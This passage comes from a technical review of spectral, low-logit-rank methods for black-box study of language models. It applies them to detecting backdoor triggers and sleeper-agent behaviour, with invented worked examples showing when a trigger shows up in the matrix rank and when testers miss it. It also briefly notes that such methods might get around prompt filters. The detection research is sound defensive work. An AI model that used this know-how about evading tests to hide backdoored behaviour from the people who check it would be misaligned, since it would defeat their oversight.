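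*Predictive state representations* describe systems that respond to inputs, as a chatbot responds to its user. They define the state as a set of predictions about the outcomes of certain future tests. The automaton recovered above has this form. After history $u$, its state is $(f(u), f(ub))$, the current output and the output if the next input were $b$. A tester can therefore express the hidden state entirely in terms of outputs. Thon and Jaeger show that the same learning scheme covers all these models.

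### Why recent work uses logits

For a language model, the obvious choice of $f(x)$ is the probability that the model writes $x$. This probability shrinks quickly with length. If each token has a probability of 0.1, a text of 20 tokens has a probability of $10^{-20}$. Every entry in a history's row includes the probability of the history itself as a factor, so a rare history has a row of near-zeros, however unusual its continuations are. This affects histories that contain a trigger, because triggers are rare by design. Dividing each row by the probability of its history removes this effect without changing the rank, but the entries for long futures still become tiny.

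The softmax function causes a deeper difficulty. Imagine a model that writes only a and b. After a text with $k$ b's, it gives b a logit of $k/2$ and a a logit of $-k/2$, so the probability of b is $1/(1+e^{-k})$. Take histories and futures that contain zero, one and two b's. The logits of b (left) and its probabilities (right) are

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 1.5 \\ 1 & 1.5 & 2 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 0.50 & 0.73 & 0.88 \\ 0.73 & 0.88 & 0.95 \\ 0.88 & 0.95 & 0.98 \end{bmatrix}.$$

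The left matrix has rank 2 at any size, because each entry is one number from the history plus one from the future. The right matrix has rank 3, and its rank rises with each further count of b's in the histories and futures. A weighted automaton could reproduce the logits exactly with two states, but would need infinitely many to reproduce the probabilities exactly.

For other systems, probabilities are a simpler choice than logits. Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins and generates a text by tossing it repeatedly. This process is a hidden Markov model with two states, so its text probabilities have rank 2. Its logits have infinite rank, because each one contains the logarithm of a weighted average.

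*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* reports that a language model's logits have far more structure than its raw probabilities. Logits are also easier to model because they can take any value. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Input Switched Affine Networks* that a linear model of probabilities must always produce normalised ones, which severely restricts its matrices.

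### The extended logit matrix

Golowich and colleagues build their matrix from logits with the average subtracted, which they call *mean-centred logits*. For a next token $z$ after a text $y$, with $|\Sigma|$ tokens in the vocabulary,

$$L(z \mid y) = \log P(z \mid y) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'} \log P(z' \mid y).$$

The *extended logit matrix* has a row for each history $h$ and a column for each pair of a future $f$ and a next token $z$. The entry is $L(z \mid hf)$, the centred logit of $z$ after $h$ followed by $f$. The matrix is constructed like the Hankel matrix, using the logit of a text's last token given everything before it. A row that covers all futures up to a certain length is enough to generate continuations up to that length. The *logit rank* of a model is the largest rank of any such matrix, over all choices of histories and futures.

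Almost every large language model has a simpler low-rank property that is easy to confuse with this one. Its last layer turns a vector of a few thousand numbers into logits for the whole vocabulary, so a matrix of next-token logits with no futures can't have a rank above a few thousand. That limit doesn't apply once futures are included. Golowich and colleagues show this with an extreme case where the last layer receives a single number. The logits after any text are then that number times a fixed pattern, but the number can depend on the text in any way. Arranged by history and future, these numbers can form any matrix, and its rank can grow exponentially with the length of the texts. The architecture of the last layer therefore doesn't guarantee a low rank in the extended matrix, so finding one reveals something about the model's behaviour.

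Real models have low logit rank only approximately. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* defines a model's logit rank as approximately $d$ if a matrix of rank $d$ is close to the model's logits on average over histories and futures drawn mostly from the model's own text. A history the model almost never writes has almost no weight in that average. A backdoored model can therefore have the same approximate logit rank as a clean one, even if it behaves completely differently after the trigger.

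### Input-switched affine networks

Low logit rank also corresponds to a particular kind of machine. Foerster and colleagues designed the *input-switched affine network*, or ISAN, as a neural network simple enough to analyse completely. It keeps a state vector, and each token selects the matrix that updates it. Golowich and colleagues also let the matrices depend on the position in the text, which makes the network *time-varying*. At step $t$, the network draws a token $z_t$ and updates its state $x$:

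$$z_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(B_t\,x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1}.$$

The matrix $B_t$ turns the state into logits, and the token drawn from them determines which matrix $A_{z_t,t}$ acts on the state. The only nonlinear step is the softmax, and its result affects the state only through the choice of token. "Affine" refers to a constant vector that the original design adds at each update. A state coordinate that always equals 1 lets the matrices add this vector themselves. For instance, the model that counts b's in the example with a and b is an ISAN with state $(1, k)$, where a leaves the state unchanged and b raises $k$ by 1.

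Golowich and colleagues prove that, for texts of length $T$, a time-varying ISAN with $d$ state dimensions can reproduce a language model exactly if and only if the extended logit matrix has rank at most $d$ at every cut $t$. The matrix at cut $t$ includes all histories of length $t$ and all futures that fit within the total length $T$.

Building the network from a low-rank matrix starts with choosing $d$ basis histories at each length. The row of any other history is a weighted sum of the basis rows, and the state is the list of weights. When a new token arrives, the same weights apply to the basis histories with that token added, and $A_{z,t}$ re-expresses those longer histories in the basis for the next length. The next-token logits are the same weighted sum of the basis histories' logits, which $B_t$ stores. Conversely, an ISAN's logits after a history and a future are a linear function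 of its $d$-dimensional state after the history, so the matrix's rank can't exceed $d$. Centring the logits keeps these relations linear because it only subtracts a mean, whereas ordinary log-probabilities subtract the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is not a linear operation.

The theorem applies to histories of equal length. Because the matrices can change with position, mixing histories of ten lengths could raise the measured rank up to tenfold, even if the model retains no more about any single text. Golowich and colleagues show that an ISAN with fixed matrices can imitate a time-varying one, but their construction multiplies the number of dimensions by $T$. A tester who wants to attribute extra rank to memory should therefore use histories with the same number of tokens.

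An ISAN can model real text, at least on a small scale. Foerster and colleagues trained one to predict Wikipedia text character by character. With about 1.3 million parameters, it needed 1.58 bits per character (lower is better), against 1.59 for an LSTM, a standard nonlinear network of the time. A linear network that used one matrix for all characters needed 3.1 bits, so most of the performance came from switching the matrix according to the input character. On a larger text dataset, the ISAN did clearly worse than an LSTM of similar size, needing 1.36 bits per character against 1.1.

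An ISAN can be small even when its rule is hard to discover from samples. Golowich and colleagues consider *noisy parity*, in which the model writes a string of random bits and then one more bit, which usually shows whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Two dimensions are enough at any length, because the rank measures how much information the system must carry forward, and here that is only the running parity. Yet cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can find the secret subset from samples alone.

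### What the rank means for a transformer

The equivalence theorem concerns behaviour, so it applies to any language model, whatever its design. *Characterizing Predictive Salience via Hankel Spectra*, a research note, gives the example that a neural network and a lookup table have identical Hankel matrices if they compute the same function. For texts of limited length, some $d$ always exists because a matrix's rank can't exceed its number of rows, so the theorem is informative only when $d$ is small.

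A transformer, the design behind most large language models, has no fixed list of state variables for the rank to count. It processes all the earlier tokens through many nonlinear layers. The rank is the size of the smallest linear description of its behavior, which can be much larger or smaller than the number of facts the transformer uses.

Golowich and colleagues show that an ISAN with 11 dimensions can read ten bits early in a text and repeat them later, as accurately as desired. If the model must instead answer "yes" when a later ten-bit password matches the earlier bits, and "no" otherwise, each of the 1,024 possible histories has its own matching future, so the rank is 1,024. The model has to store the same ten bits for both tasks, but a linear description of the second needs a separate dimension for every password.

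A nonlinear output can raise the rank further. If the model that counts b's passed its count through an S-shaped curve before producing a logit, the logits would have infinite rank, like the probabilities above, although the model would still track only one number.

A low rank doesn't mean that a task is easy for a transformer either. Tracking whether a text has contained an odd or even number of b's takes at most two dimensions, but according to *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026), standard transformers often fail at this kind of task on texts longer than those they trained on. Mohri's remedy is to run a small weighted automaton alongside the transformer. The rank does limit the size of the automaton, because the automaton's state changes linearly.

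The rank still gives a lower bound on a nonlinear model's memory. If the exact rank is $r$, at least $r$ histories have different rows, so the model must distinguish at least $r$ situations, which takes at least $\log_2 r$ bits. A rank of 1,000 therefore implies at least ten bits, but the model need not store 1,000 separate facts. If the rank rises, the model may be using information it already had in a more complicated way.

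## What have spectral methods recovered from trained models?

Any function on texts has a Hankel matrix, but no theorem guarantees that a trained model's matrix has low rank, so researchers have had to check by experiment. For small networks, they have rebuilt the whole model as a weighted automaton and compared the two. For large language models, they have measured the singular values of matrices of logits to see how few patterns account for most of the behaviour.

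### Automata from recurrent networks

Ayache and colleagues tested their query-only method on recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and update an internal vector at each step. They trained one network for each of 48 synthetic tasks from a machine-learning competition. The training strings came from probabilistic machines with 6 to 73 states and alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols. These machines were hidden Markov models and close relatives, so a weighted automaton could in principle represent each one exactly. They also used two real datasets: English verbs spelled letter by letter, and fuel-consumption readings from trucks, converted into symbols. They used between 300 and 1,400 histories and the same number of futures, and kept between 1 and 100 singular values.

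They judged the fit by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a set of strings. On all but two of the synthetic tasks, the automaton's perplexity was close to the network's. On the real data for the verbs, the fit improved when they doubled the number of histories and futures from 400 to 800. For the trucks, perplexity fluctuated erratically as the rank grew, but it reached 1.35, compared with a best possible value of 1.25.

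The automaton looks worse on a second measure, which scores how well it ranks the five most likely next symbols at each point in a string, with 1 as a perfect score. It scores above 0.9 on 28 of the 47 synthetic tasks in the team's results table for the competition's test strings, and below 0.8 on 12. On task 34, the automaton's perplexity is within 0.2% of the network's, but its ranking score is only 0.57. It also gives 41% of the test strings a negative number, which can't be a probability.

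Perplexity does not reveal these errors because the team's formula weights each string by its probability. An automaton can be wrong about a large share of the strings and still score well if those strings are unlikely. Ayache and colleagues draw this conclusion about the truck data, where over 40% of strings received negative values at high ranks while perplexity stayed near its best. They reasonably count this as a good approximation for compressing a model, but it is a serious weakness for finding a trigger, because a string that contains a trigger is unlikely by design.

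The ranks that gave the best fit are also poor estimates of the number of states in the machine that generated the strings. For task 37, that machine had 69 states, but an automaton with 11 states matched the network's perplexity to five decimal places. For task 3, the machine had 25 states and the best automaton had 71. The network may have learned something simpler or more complicated than the machine that produced its data. The fit also barely changes once the rank is high enough, so the choice of best rank depends on tiny differences. Ayache and colleagues chose the best rank using the same strings they used to report the score, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new strings.

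### Searching with the network's internal states

A tester who can read a network's internal vector can look for behaviour that randomly chosen strings have missed. In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) build an automaton from a table of query results, then search for a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the network disagree by more than a set amount. They add the counterexample to the table, rebuild the automaton and search again.

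They use the internal vectors to guide this search. A regression translates each vector into the corresponding state of the automaton, and the algorithm keeps a queue of candidate strings, with the most likely counterexamples first. If the search has already examined enough strings that lead to nearly the same state, it doesn't extend the current string. Otherwise it appends each possible next symbol to it and puts the longer strings in the queue.

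Okudono and colleagues report that the resulting automata were more accurate than those from a simpler adaptation of the same learning algorithm, and ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. They also extracted an automaton from a network that scored strings of balanced parentheses. The automaton approximated the scoring up to a certain depth of nesting, though no weighted automaton can reproduce it at every depth.

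This search is closer to what is needed for finding triggers, because it looks for disagreements and doesn't rely on an average. It could still miss a trigger of several symbols if the first few leave the network in a state that looks ordinary, because the search may then stop extending the string before the trigger is complete. Discarding small singular values poses another risk. Okudono and colleagues discard those below a cut-off, and they warn that with a high cut-off the algorithm tends to ignore the counterexample it has just found. They lower the cut-off when the search keeps returning the same counterexample.

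Rare symbols are a much bigger problem in natural language. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, group a network's output probabilities into clusters, treat each cluster as a state, and count how each word moves the network between states. One of their news datasets has about 206,000 words, of which 20,317 are different. They estimate that about half of the different words occur no more than twice, so the matrix for each of those words is estimated from one or two observations.

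When Wei and colleagues have never seen a word in a given state, they estimate its effect by combining what it did in similar states with some probability that the word changes nothing. This is sensible for ordinary rare words, which probably behave that way. But if a word were a trigger that worked only in states where they had never seen it, the automaton would show ordinary behaviour there because they had assumed it.

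### The singular values of language models

Golowich and colleagues measured the singular values of the extended logit matrix for five small open models, with one to seven billion parameters. Four are transformers (two sizes of OLMo, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma), and the fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model.

They built the matrix from ordinary text by taking a 200-character passage from each sampled document and cutting it at a random point after the fiftieth character. The first parts of some passages became histories and the second parts of others became futures, so every combined text switches documents at the cut. With 10,000 histories, 10,000 futures and roughly 100,000 possible next tokens, the full matrix would have about ten trillion entries. They kept only the 50 most likely next tokens for each future, which leaves about five billion entries.

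In every trained model, the singular values fell as a power law, with the $i$-th largest roughly $C\,i^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model and the text. When $\alpha$ is larger, the singular values fall faster, so the matrix is easier to approximate with a few patterns.

| Model | Text | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | Wikipedia | 0.536 |
| OLMo-1b | Wikipedia | 0.561 |
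| Mamba-1.4b | Wikipedia | 0.563 |
| Gemma-1b | Wikipedia | 0.565 |
| Llama-1b | Wikipedia | 0.573 |
| OLMo-1b | Web pages | 0.539 |
| OLMo-1b | Computer code | 0.589 |
| OLMo-1b | Mathematics | 0.590 |
| OLMo-1b | Scientific papers | 0.598 |
| OLMo-1b before training | Wikipedia | 0.374 |

The choice of tokens made little difference to the exponent. For OLMo-1b, it was 0.543 with 200 tokens kept per future and 0.527 with 50 random tokens. Mamba and the transformers agree closely, which suggests that the pattern comes from language or from training on it rather than from one architecture. The untrained model has the same architecture as the trained OLMo-1b but a much lower exponent, which supports this.

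The histories in this experiment have different lengths. Mixing lengths can only raise the rank, so it doesn't explain why the singular values fall so fast.

### Why one half is the dividing line

As in the small example at the start, each pattern's share of the sum of the matrix's squared entries is proportional to its squared singular value. Under the power law, the $i$-th squared singular value is proportional to $i^{-2\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1/2, the sum of these terms stays finite however many there are, so a fixed number of patterns can account for any chosen share below 100%. If $\alpha$ is less than 1/2, the sum grows without limit as the matrix grows, and any fixed number of patterns accounts for a shrinking share.

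The next table applies this formula to ideal matrices whose singular values follow the power law exactly, so its values are calculated rather than measured. It gives the share of the sum of squared singular values that the best rank-100 approximation leaves out.

| Number of singular values | $\alpha = 0.536$ | $\alpha = 0.374$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 38% | 75% |
| 1 million | 52% | 93% |
| 100 million | 58% | 98% |
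| No limit | 69% | 100% |

The matrix of all possible histories is far too large to measure in full, so experiments can sample only a small part of it. Golowich and colleagues found nearly the same power law in matrices with 2, 4, 8 and 16 times fewer entries. They infer that it would also hold in larger matrices, so that for any given accuracy, a fixed rank could approximate the whole model.

That fixed rank could be enormous when the exponent is so close to 1/2. If the singular values followed the power law exactly with $\alpha = 0.536$, a rank of about 8,600 would leave out half of the sum of their squares, whatever the matrix's size. Leaving out only a tenth would take a rank of about 44 trillion, or about 72,000 with the exponent for scientific papers, 0.598. Real matrices are somewhat easier to approximate because their first few singular values lie above the power law, and Golowich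 and colleagues leave the largest out of the fit. Even so, a "low-rank" matrix here has a long tail of slowly shrinking singular values rather than a small number of states and nothing more, and a weak extra pattern has to be found somewhere in that tail.

A small error in the fitted exponent could also invalidate the extrapolation. Golowich and colleagues note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as they add histories and futures. If it fell below 1/2, no fixed rank would be enough for matrices of every size. Their measurements suggest this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

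They also used a measure of accuracy that relates more directly to the text a model writes. They turned each approximate row of logits back into probabilities and computed the *KL divergence* from the model's real probabilities. This is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. As the rank rose from 5 to 500, the average divergence also fell as a power law, at about the same rate in large and small matrices. Like perplexity, this is an average, so a bad error on a few histories would hardly affect it.

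The low-rank structure appears early in training. Golowich and colleagues tracked OLMo-1b from random initialization through more than two trillion training tokens. The approximation error dropped sharply at first, then rose slowly towards its final value. So if a new version of a model is harder to approximate than the old one, further training on harmless text could be the reason.

### Do the patterns depend on the futures?

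In a low-rank matrix, many rows are weighted sums of other rows. Golowich and colleagues asked whether these relations between histories still hold when the experimenter chooses different futures.

They first looked for the row most similar to each history. A passage about an airfield in Nigeria was closest to one about a military air base in Canada, and a passage about a German submarine was closest to one about a German floatplane. Some matches did not make sense, such as a text on airline deregulation paired with one about Green parties.

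For a more systematic test, they kept about 10,000 Wikipedia histories and shuffled the tokens of about 5,000 futures among one another, which turned the futures into nonsense. They then compared the column spaces of the matrices for the original and shuffled futures. The *column space* is the set of patterns across the histories that weighted sums of the columns can produce, and it determines which linear relations hold between the rows. They computed the angles between the two spaces, where a cosine of 1 means a shared direction. At ranks from 10 to 322, a large fraction of the cosines were close to 1, far more than for random spaces of the same size. So if one history's row is nearly a weighted sum of other rows when sensible text follows, the same is usually true when nonsense follows.

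Many different futures can reveal a history's effect on the model's later outputs, so a tester may not need to guess a meaningful future. However, the result concerns the strongest few hundred patterns in ordinary text. It doesn't show that gibberish would reveal a state that affects the output only in a special situation, such as a request to write code.

Golowich and colleagues also found overlap between the column spaces of every pair of trained models they compared. The untrained OLMo-1b overlaps much less with the others, though still a little more than chance. A tester could therefore look for relations that hold in a trusted reference model but break in the suspect model. However, the overlap is only partial, so many relations would also differ between two harmless models.

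### Predicting one prompt from others

Golowich and colleagues also used these relations between rows to generate text. Their method, LinGen, continues a prompt by combining the model's logits for other prompts.

They took 50 target prompts from Wikipedia and 40,000 histories from other Wikipedia passages. They used regression on 10,000 futures to find weights that express each target's row as a weighted sum of the histories' rows. To generate the first token, they queried OLMo-1b on all 40,000 histories, combined the logits with those weights, and sampled a token from the result. They then added this token to the end of every history and repeated the process. A 15-token continuation took 600,000 queries, none of which contained the target prompt.

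They wrote five continuations for each target and compared the probabilities at each step with those OLMo-1b gives after the real prompt. In a harder version, they shuffled the tokens of all the histories and futures, so the weighted sum consisted entirely of gibberish. The table shows the KL divergence summed over the 15 tokens, where lower is better.

| Method | Wikipedia histories | Shuffled histories |
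|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen with weights fitted to the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b at an earlier stage of training | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| OLMo-1b reading only the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |

The weighted sum of unrelated passages came closer to OLMo-1b than an earlier version of OLMo-1b did, even when the passages were gibberish. After a prompt about a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, some continuations built from gibberish mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa, also in Oklahoma. The model that saw only the last five tokens did far worse, so the weights in the sum must carry information from further back in the prompt.

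The second row shows why the matrix needs futures longer than one token. Weights fitted only to the next token worked well for the first token, but the text soon went off course. Two histories can lead to the same next word and still differ in what follows. A latched trigger could likewise leave the next word ordinary but change the reply later.

To fit LinGen's weights, Golowich and colleagues had to query the target prompt itself with all 10,000 futures. They expect that a different, perhaps weaker model could supply the weights, given the overlap between models, but leave this for later work. They also suggest that such methods might get around prompt filters.

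The need to query the target limits the search for hidden triggers, because a tester can't fit weights for a triggered prompt without sending one. Weights from a clean model would predict that model's response to the prompt, so they would be wrong where the backdoor acts. That error would be useful evidence, but the tester would see it only after sending the suspect model the triggered prompt.

### Learning a smaller copy

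In October 2025, Golowich and colleagues left open whether their learning theory could cover models whose logit rank is only approximately low. Six weeks later, the same three researchers published an algorithm for this case in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* and proved that it is efficient under certain conditions. They ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000.

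The copy writes recognisable but clumsy stories. One begins with an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". A linear state of 4,000 numbers can evidently hold enough information to produce simple sentences. Two short samples can't show how closely the copy follows the original. Copying even this toy model also required thousands of dimensions.

The same paper repeats the singular-value experiment on OLMo2-1b with different text and a different error measure. The team had the model generate 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures, each 1 to 20 tokens long, and measured the average absolute error in the logits. The error was again nearly the same in smaller matrices, but it fell slowly as the rank $d$ of the approximation increased, roughly in proportion to $d^{-0.1}$. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 removes only 37% of the error, and halving the error takes about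 a thousand times the rank. This agrees with the slow decay of the singular values, though it comes from the same researchers and model family.

### From a transformer to an automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, start from the transformer's design instead of measuring its outputs. They consider a simplified transformer with one layer, whose central operation is attention. For the latest token, attention computes a weighted average of vectors belonging to all the tokens so far:

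$$\frac{w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \cdots + w_nv_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the information token $i$ contributes, and the weight $w_i$ measures how relevant token $i$ is to the latest token. It is the exponential of the product of two vectors, $q$ from the latest token and $k_i$ from token $i$. The numerator and denominator are both running totals, so a recurrent network can compute them by adding one term for each token it reads. In the second step, Agarwal and colleagues apply the spectral learning algorithm to this recurrent network, which gives a weighted automaton.

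In the first step, both totals depend on $q$, which comes from the last token, so the recurrent network would have to know the last token before it started reading. In this simplified transformer, $q$ depends only on which token comes last, so the network could keep a separate pair of totals for every token in the vocabulary, but this would multiply the size of its state by the size of the vocabulary. This fix wouldn't carry over directly to a transformer with several layers, where $q$ in the later layers depends on the whole text before it.

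The second step is exact only if the Hankel matrix has low rank, which the reduction doesn't prove. When the rank is high, Agarwal and colleagues bound the automaton's error in terms of what the approximation discards. Their method also requires every string up to a chosen length as both a history and a future. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the two-token strings alone would give ten billion rows. The researchers state that these requirements prevented them from implementing the method and evaluating it on real transformers. The reduction therefore links the two kinds of model in theory but adds no evidence about the rank of a trained model.

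### State-space models

For one family of networks, the singular values can be calculated directly from the weights. The basic layer of a state-space model is a linear system with matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, like those that engineers identify. The singular values of its infinite Hankel matrix are called *Hankel singular values*. If the layer's memory fades over time, two matrices determine them:

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k, \qquad Q = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k.$$

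$P$ measures how strongly inputs drive each direction of the state, and $Q$ measures how strongly each direction affects later outputs. The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$. For the earlier system with response $0.5^k + 0.1 \times 0.9^k$, they are 1.63 and 0.23, which match the values from the infinite matrix of outputs. An unreachable or unobservable state adds only a singular value of zero.

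Engineers use these values to simplify a system by removing the directions of the state with small values, which has little effect on the output. The same calculation can show which dimensions of a trained state-space layer matter. However, it requires the weights, so it isn't a black-box test. It also describes one layer at a time, whereas a complete model has nonlinear steps between layers. In Mamba, the matrices change with the input, so there is no single $A$ from which to compute $P$ and $Q$.

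A tester has to use a Mamba model's outputs to measure the whole model, as Golowich and colleagues did to obtain the exponent of 0.563. They also prove that an input-switched affine network can represent a linear state-space layer, which connects the two approaches. However, the exponent describes how the whole model's logits vary over a sample of texts, while Hankel singular values describe everything that one linear layer can do from rest.

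### What text did these experiments use?

Ayache and colleagues chose each symbol at random, so with an alphabet of 23 symbols, a particular five-symbol sequence would appear at a given position in about one of every 6.4 million strings. Golowich and colleagues sampled published text. If one passage in a million contained a trigger, 10,000 histories would have about a 1% chance of including it. OLMo2-1b generated its own histories, and a backdoored model would not necessarily generate its trigger often.

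These experiments measured how compactly a linear model can describe what networks do with common text. None of them used a model with a known backdoor or deliberately included a rare input that changes the model's behaviour. They therefore don't show whether including a single trigger would add anything visible to that description. That depends on how the trigger changes the matrix.

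## What does a hidden trigger do to the rank?

The simplest example has a trigger of one token. It is a worked calculation with invented numbers, not a measurement on a real model. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability 0.01, but with probability 0.9 once the token t has appeared anywhere in the text, so t is a latched trigger. The tester's histories are a and t, and the futures are b and t, where a and b are ordinary tokens. Each entry is the probability of misbehaviour after the joined text:

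| | Future b | Future t |
|---|---|---|
| History a | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| History t | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. A clean model's matrix would have 0.01 in every cell and a rank of 1. The extra dimension records only whether t has appeared.

The result depends on where the tester puts t. The next table repeats the calculation with two more ordinary tokens, c and d.

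| Histories | Futures | First row | Second row | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, t | b, t | 0.01, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 2 |
| a, c | b, t | 0.01, 0.9 | 0.01, 0.9 | 1 |
| a, t | b, d | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1 |
| a, c | b, d | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 1 |

When t appears only in the futures, the rank falls to 1, the same as for a clean model, even though the tester has typed the trigger and recorded a 0.9. Both histories lead to the same outputs, so the model doesn't need to keep track of which one occurred. A tester should therefore check the entries as well as the rank.

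When t appears only in the histories, its row is 90 times the other, so the two rows are proportional and the matrix has rank 1. This happens because the example measures a single number that doesn't vary between futures. Adding a column that the trigger doesn't affect, such as a constant 1, changes the rows to (0.01, 0.01, 1) and (0.9, 0.9, 1), which have rank 2. A real logit matrix has thousands of columns, and a trigger is unlikely to multiply all of them by the same factor.

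### A trigger split across the cut

Now suppose the trigger is the token $t_1$ followed immediately by $t_2$. The tester uses a and $t_1$ as histories and b and $t_2$ as futures:

| | Future b | Future $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| History a | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| History $t_1$ | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The rank is again 2, although no history or future contains the whole trigger. Joining every history to every future also tests phrases that appear in neither list, but only if some histories end in the middle of a phrase. In the experiments by Golowich and colleagues, the text switches to a different document at the cut, so a trigger could span the cut only by accident.

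The model with the trigger has singular values of about 0.90 and 0.01, compared with 0.02 and 0 for the clean model. The trigger accounts for most of the larger value, and the ordinary behaviour is now the weak second pattern. A tester who discarded the 0.01 as noise would get a rank of 1 and miss the real sign of the trigger, which is that the largest singular value is 45 times that of the clean model.

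### How many dimensions does a trigger add?

Real models have more complicated clean behaviour, but the same reasoning limits how much a latched trigger can add. Let $g(x)$ be the clean model's logit for some token after text $x$, and suppose that a one-token trigger adds a fixed amount $c$ to it from then on. The backdoored model's logit is

$$f(x) = g(x) + c - c\,n(x),$$

where $n(x)$ is 1 if $x$ does not contain the trigger and 0 if it does. A joined text $uv$ is free of the trigger exactly when $u$ and $v$ both are, so $n(uv) = n(u)\,n(v)$. A matrix of such products has rank 1, as does a constant matrix. The trigger therefore adds at most 2 to the rank, or at most 1 if the clean model already has a coordinate that always equals 1.

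For a phrase of $m$ tokens, $n$ has rank at most $m$, because the system must also track how much of the phrase it has just read. If the sleeper agent's five-token trigger latched and only shifted some scores, it would add at most six dimensions, which is very few compared with the rank of 4,000 that Golowich's team used to copy a toy story-writing model.

A trigger that replaces the model's whole behaviour can add much more. If the new behaviour has rank $r$ on its own, a one-token trigger can add up to $2r$. A trigger that switches the output from English to French could therefore raise the rank far more than one that makes code slightly less secure. The increase reflects how much the behaviour changes, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the change is.

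### The rank covers only what the histories reach

As with linear systems, the rank counts only the states that the tested histories reach and the tested futures reveal. *Coverage* means that the histories and futures include ones that switch the hidden behaviour on. In a model of low logit rank, the rows for a few basis histories can express every other row, but a basis for the clean histories may not include the direction that the trigger adds, so at least one tested history has to supply it.

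If a clean model and a backdoored one give the same answers to every query in the test, their matrices are identical, and no calculation can tell the two models apart. More data of the same kind doesn't help. This limit applies to any black-box test.

A near miss might be enough if it changes the logits slightly without changing the reply. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found a similar effect in models' activations. One of its backdoors fires when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the norm on the study's measure of unusual activations. This measurement requires access to the model's internals. According to the paper, it is also unlikely to help find an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related topics that a prompt might mention by chance.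 The result doesn't show whether near misses also change the logits measurably.

### When the tester cannot set the cause

A tester can't put someone else's system prompt or stored memory into a history, but this hidden context can still raise the rank if it varies between sessions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has two system prompts. In 90% of sessions it uses one under which the model misbehaves in 1% of replies. In the other 10% it uses one under which the model misbehaves in 90% of replies. A tester asks two questions in each session and records whether each reply is good or bad. Over many sessions, the proportions are:

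| | Second reply good | Second reply bad |
|---|---|---|
| First reply good | 0.883 | 0.018 |
| First reply bad | 0.018 | 0.081 |

About 9.9% of all replies are bad. If the two replies in a session were independent, both would be bad in about 1% of sessions, but here both are bad in 8.1%. After a bad first reply, the second is bad 82% of the time, compared with 2% after a good one. The table has rank 2, while a service with only one system prompt would give rank 1, so the tester has found evidence of a hidden cause without seeing or controlling it.

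If the second prompt is in use in a fraction $w$ of sessions, and the two prompts lead to misbehaviour at rates $p$ and $q$, the determinant of this table is

$$w(1-w)(p-q)^2.$$

It is zero, which means the rank is 1, only if the service always uses the same prompt or both prompts lead to the same rate.

The two questions must share a hidden context. If each went to a new session, the replies would be independent and the rank would be 1. The first reply should also be left out of the model's input for the second question. A model with its own bad reply in its input may produce another, which would give a similar table without any hidden context. If the context belongs to an account, for example, the tester could send the questions as separate requests from that account.

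Ray, Riechers and Shai work out the general structure of such mixtures in *The geometry of nonergodic composition*. Their source picks one of several hidden Markov models at the start of a sequence and never switches. The combined model keeps each model's matrix in its own block, so the state counts add, and two three-state models become one six-state model. They trained transformers on a mixture of this kind and fitted a linear map from the activations to an ideal observer's beliefs about the six states. The map accounted for about 98.5% of the variance in those beliefs, compared with about 45% for an untrained network.

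The source uses three tokens, so the next-token probabilities have only two free dimensions, while the beliefs have five. Two texts can therefore have nearly the same next-token probabilities but very different beliefs. A tester would need to compare the probabilities of longer continuations to tell them apart.

The number of distinct outcomes also limits how many contexts the table above can show. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) considers documents that each have one of $D$ hidden topics, with every word drawn at random from that topic. The matrix of probabilities for pairs of words from the same document has rank $D$, as long as $D$ is no larger than the vocabulary. A good-or-bad score has a vocabulary of two, so the table could never show more than two contexts. By the paper's formula, using two replies before the cut and two after it would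 raise the limit to three. The paper also shows that the number of samples needed to recover the topics from such a matrix grows with the square of $D$.

### A system prompt that never changes

If every session has the same system prompt $s$, there is no mixture to detect. The prompt turns each of the tester's histories $h$ into the longer history $sh$, so every row of the tester's matrix comes from the bare model's full logit matrix. The rank of the tester's matrix therefore can't exceed the bare model's logit rank, however malicious the prompt is.

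*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a user can learn about a hidden system prompt from the text alone. It treats a language model as a dynamical system whose state is the text in its context window. If the user can see all of that text, the user knows the state, but when the system prompt is hidden, different states can produce the same output.

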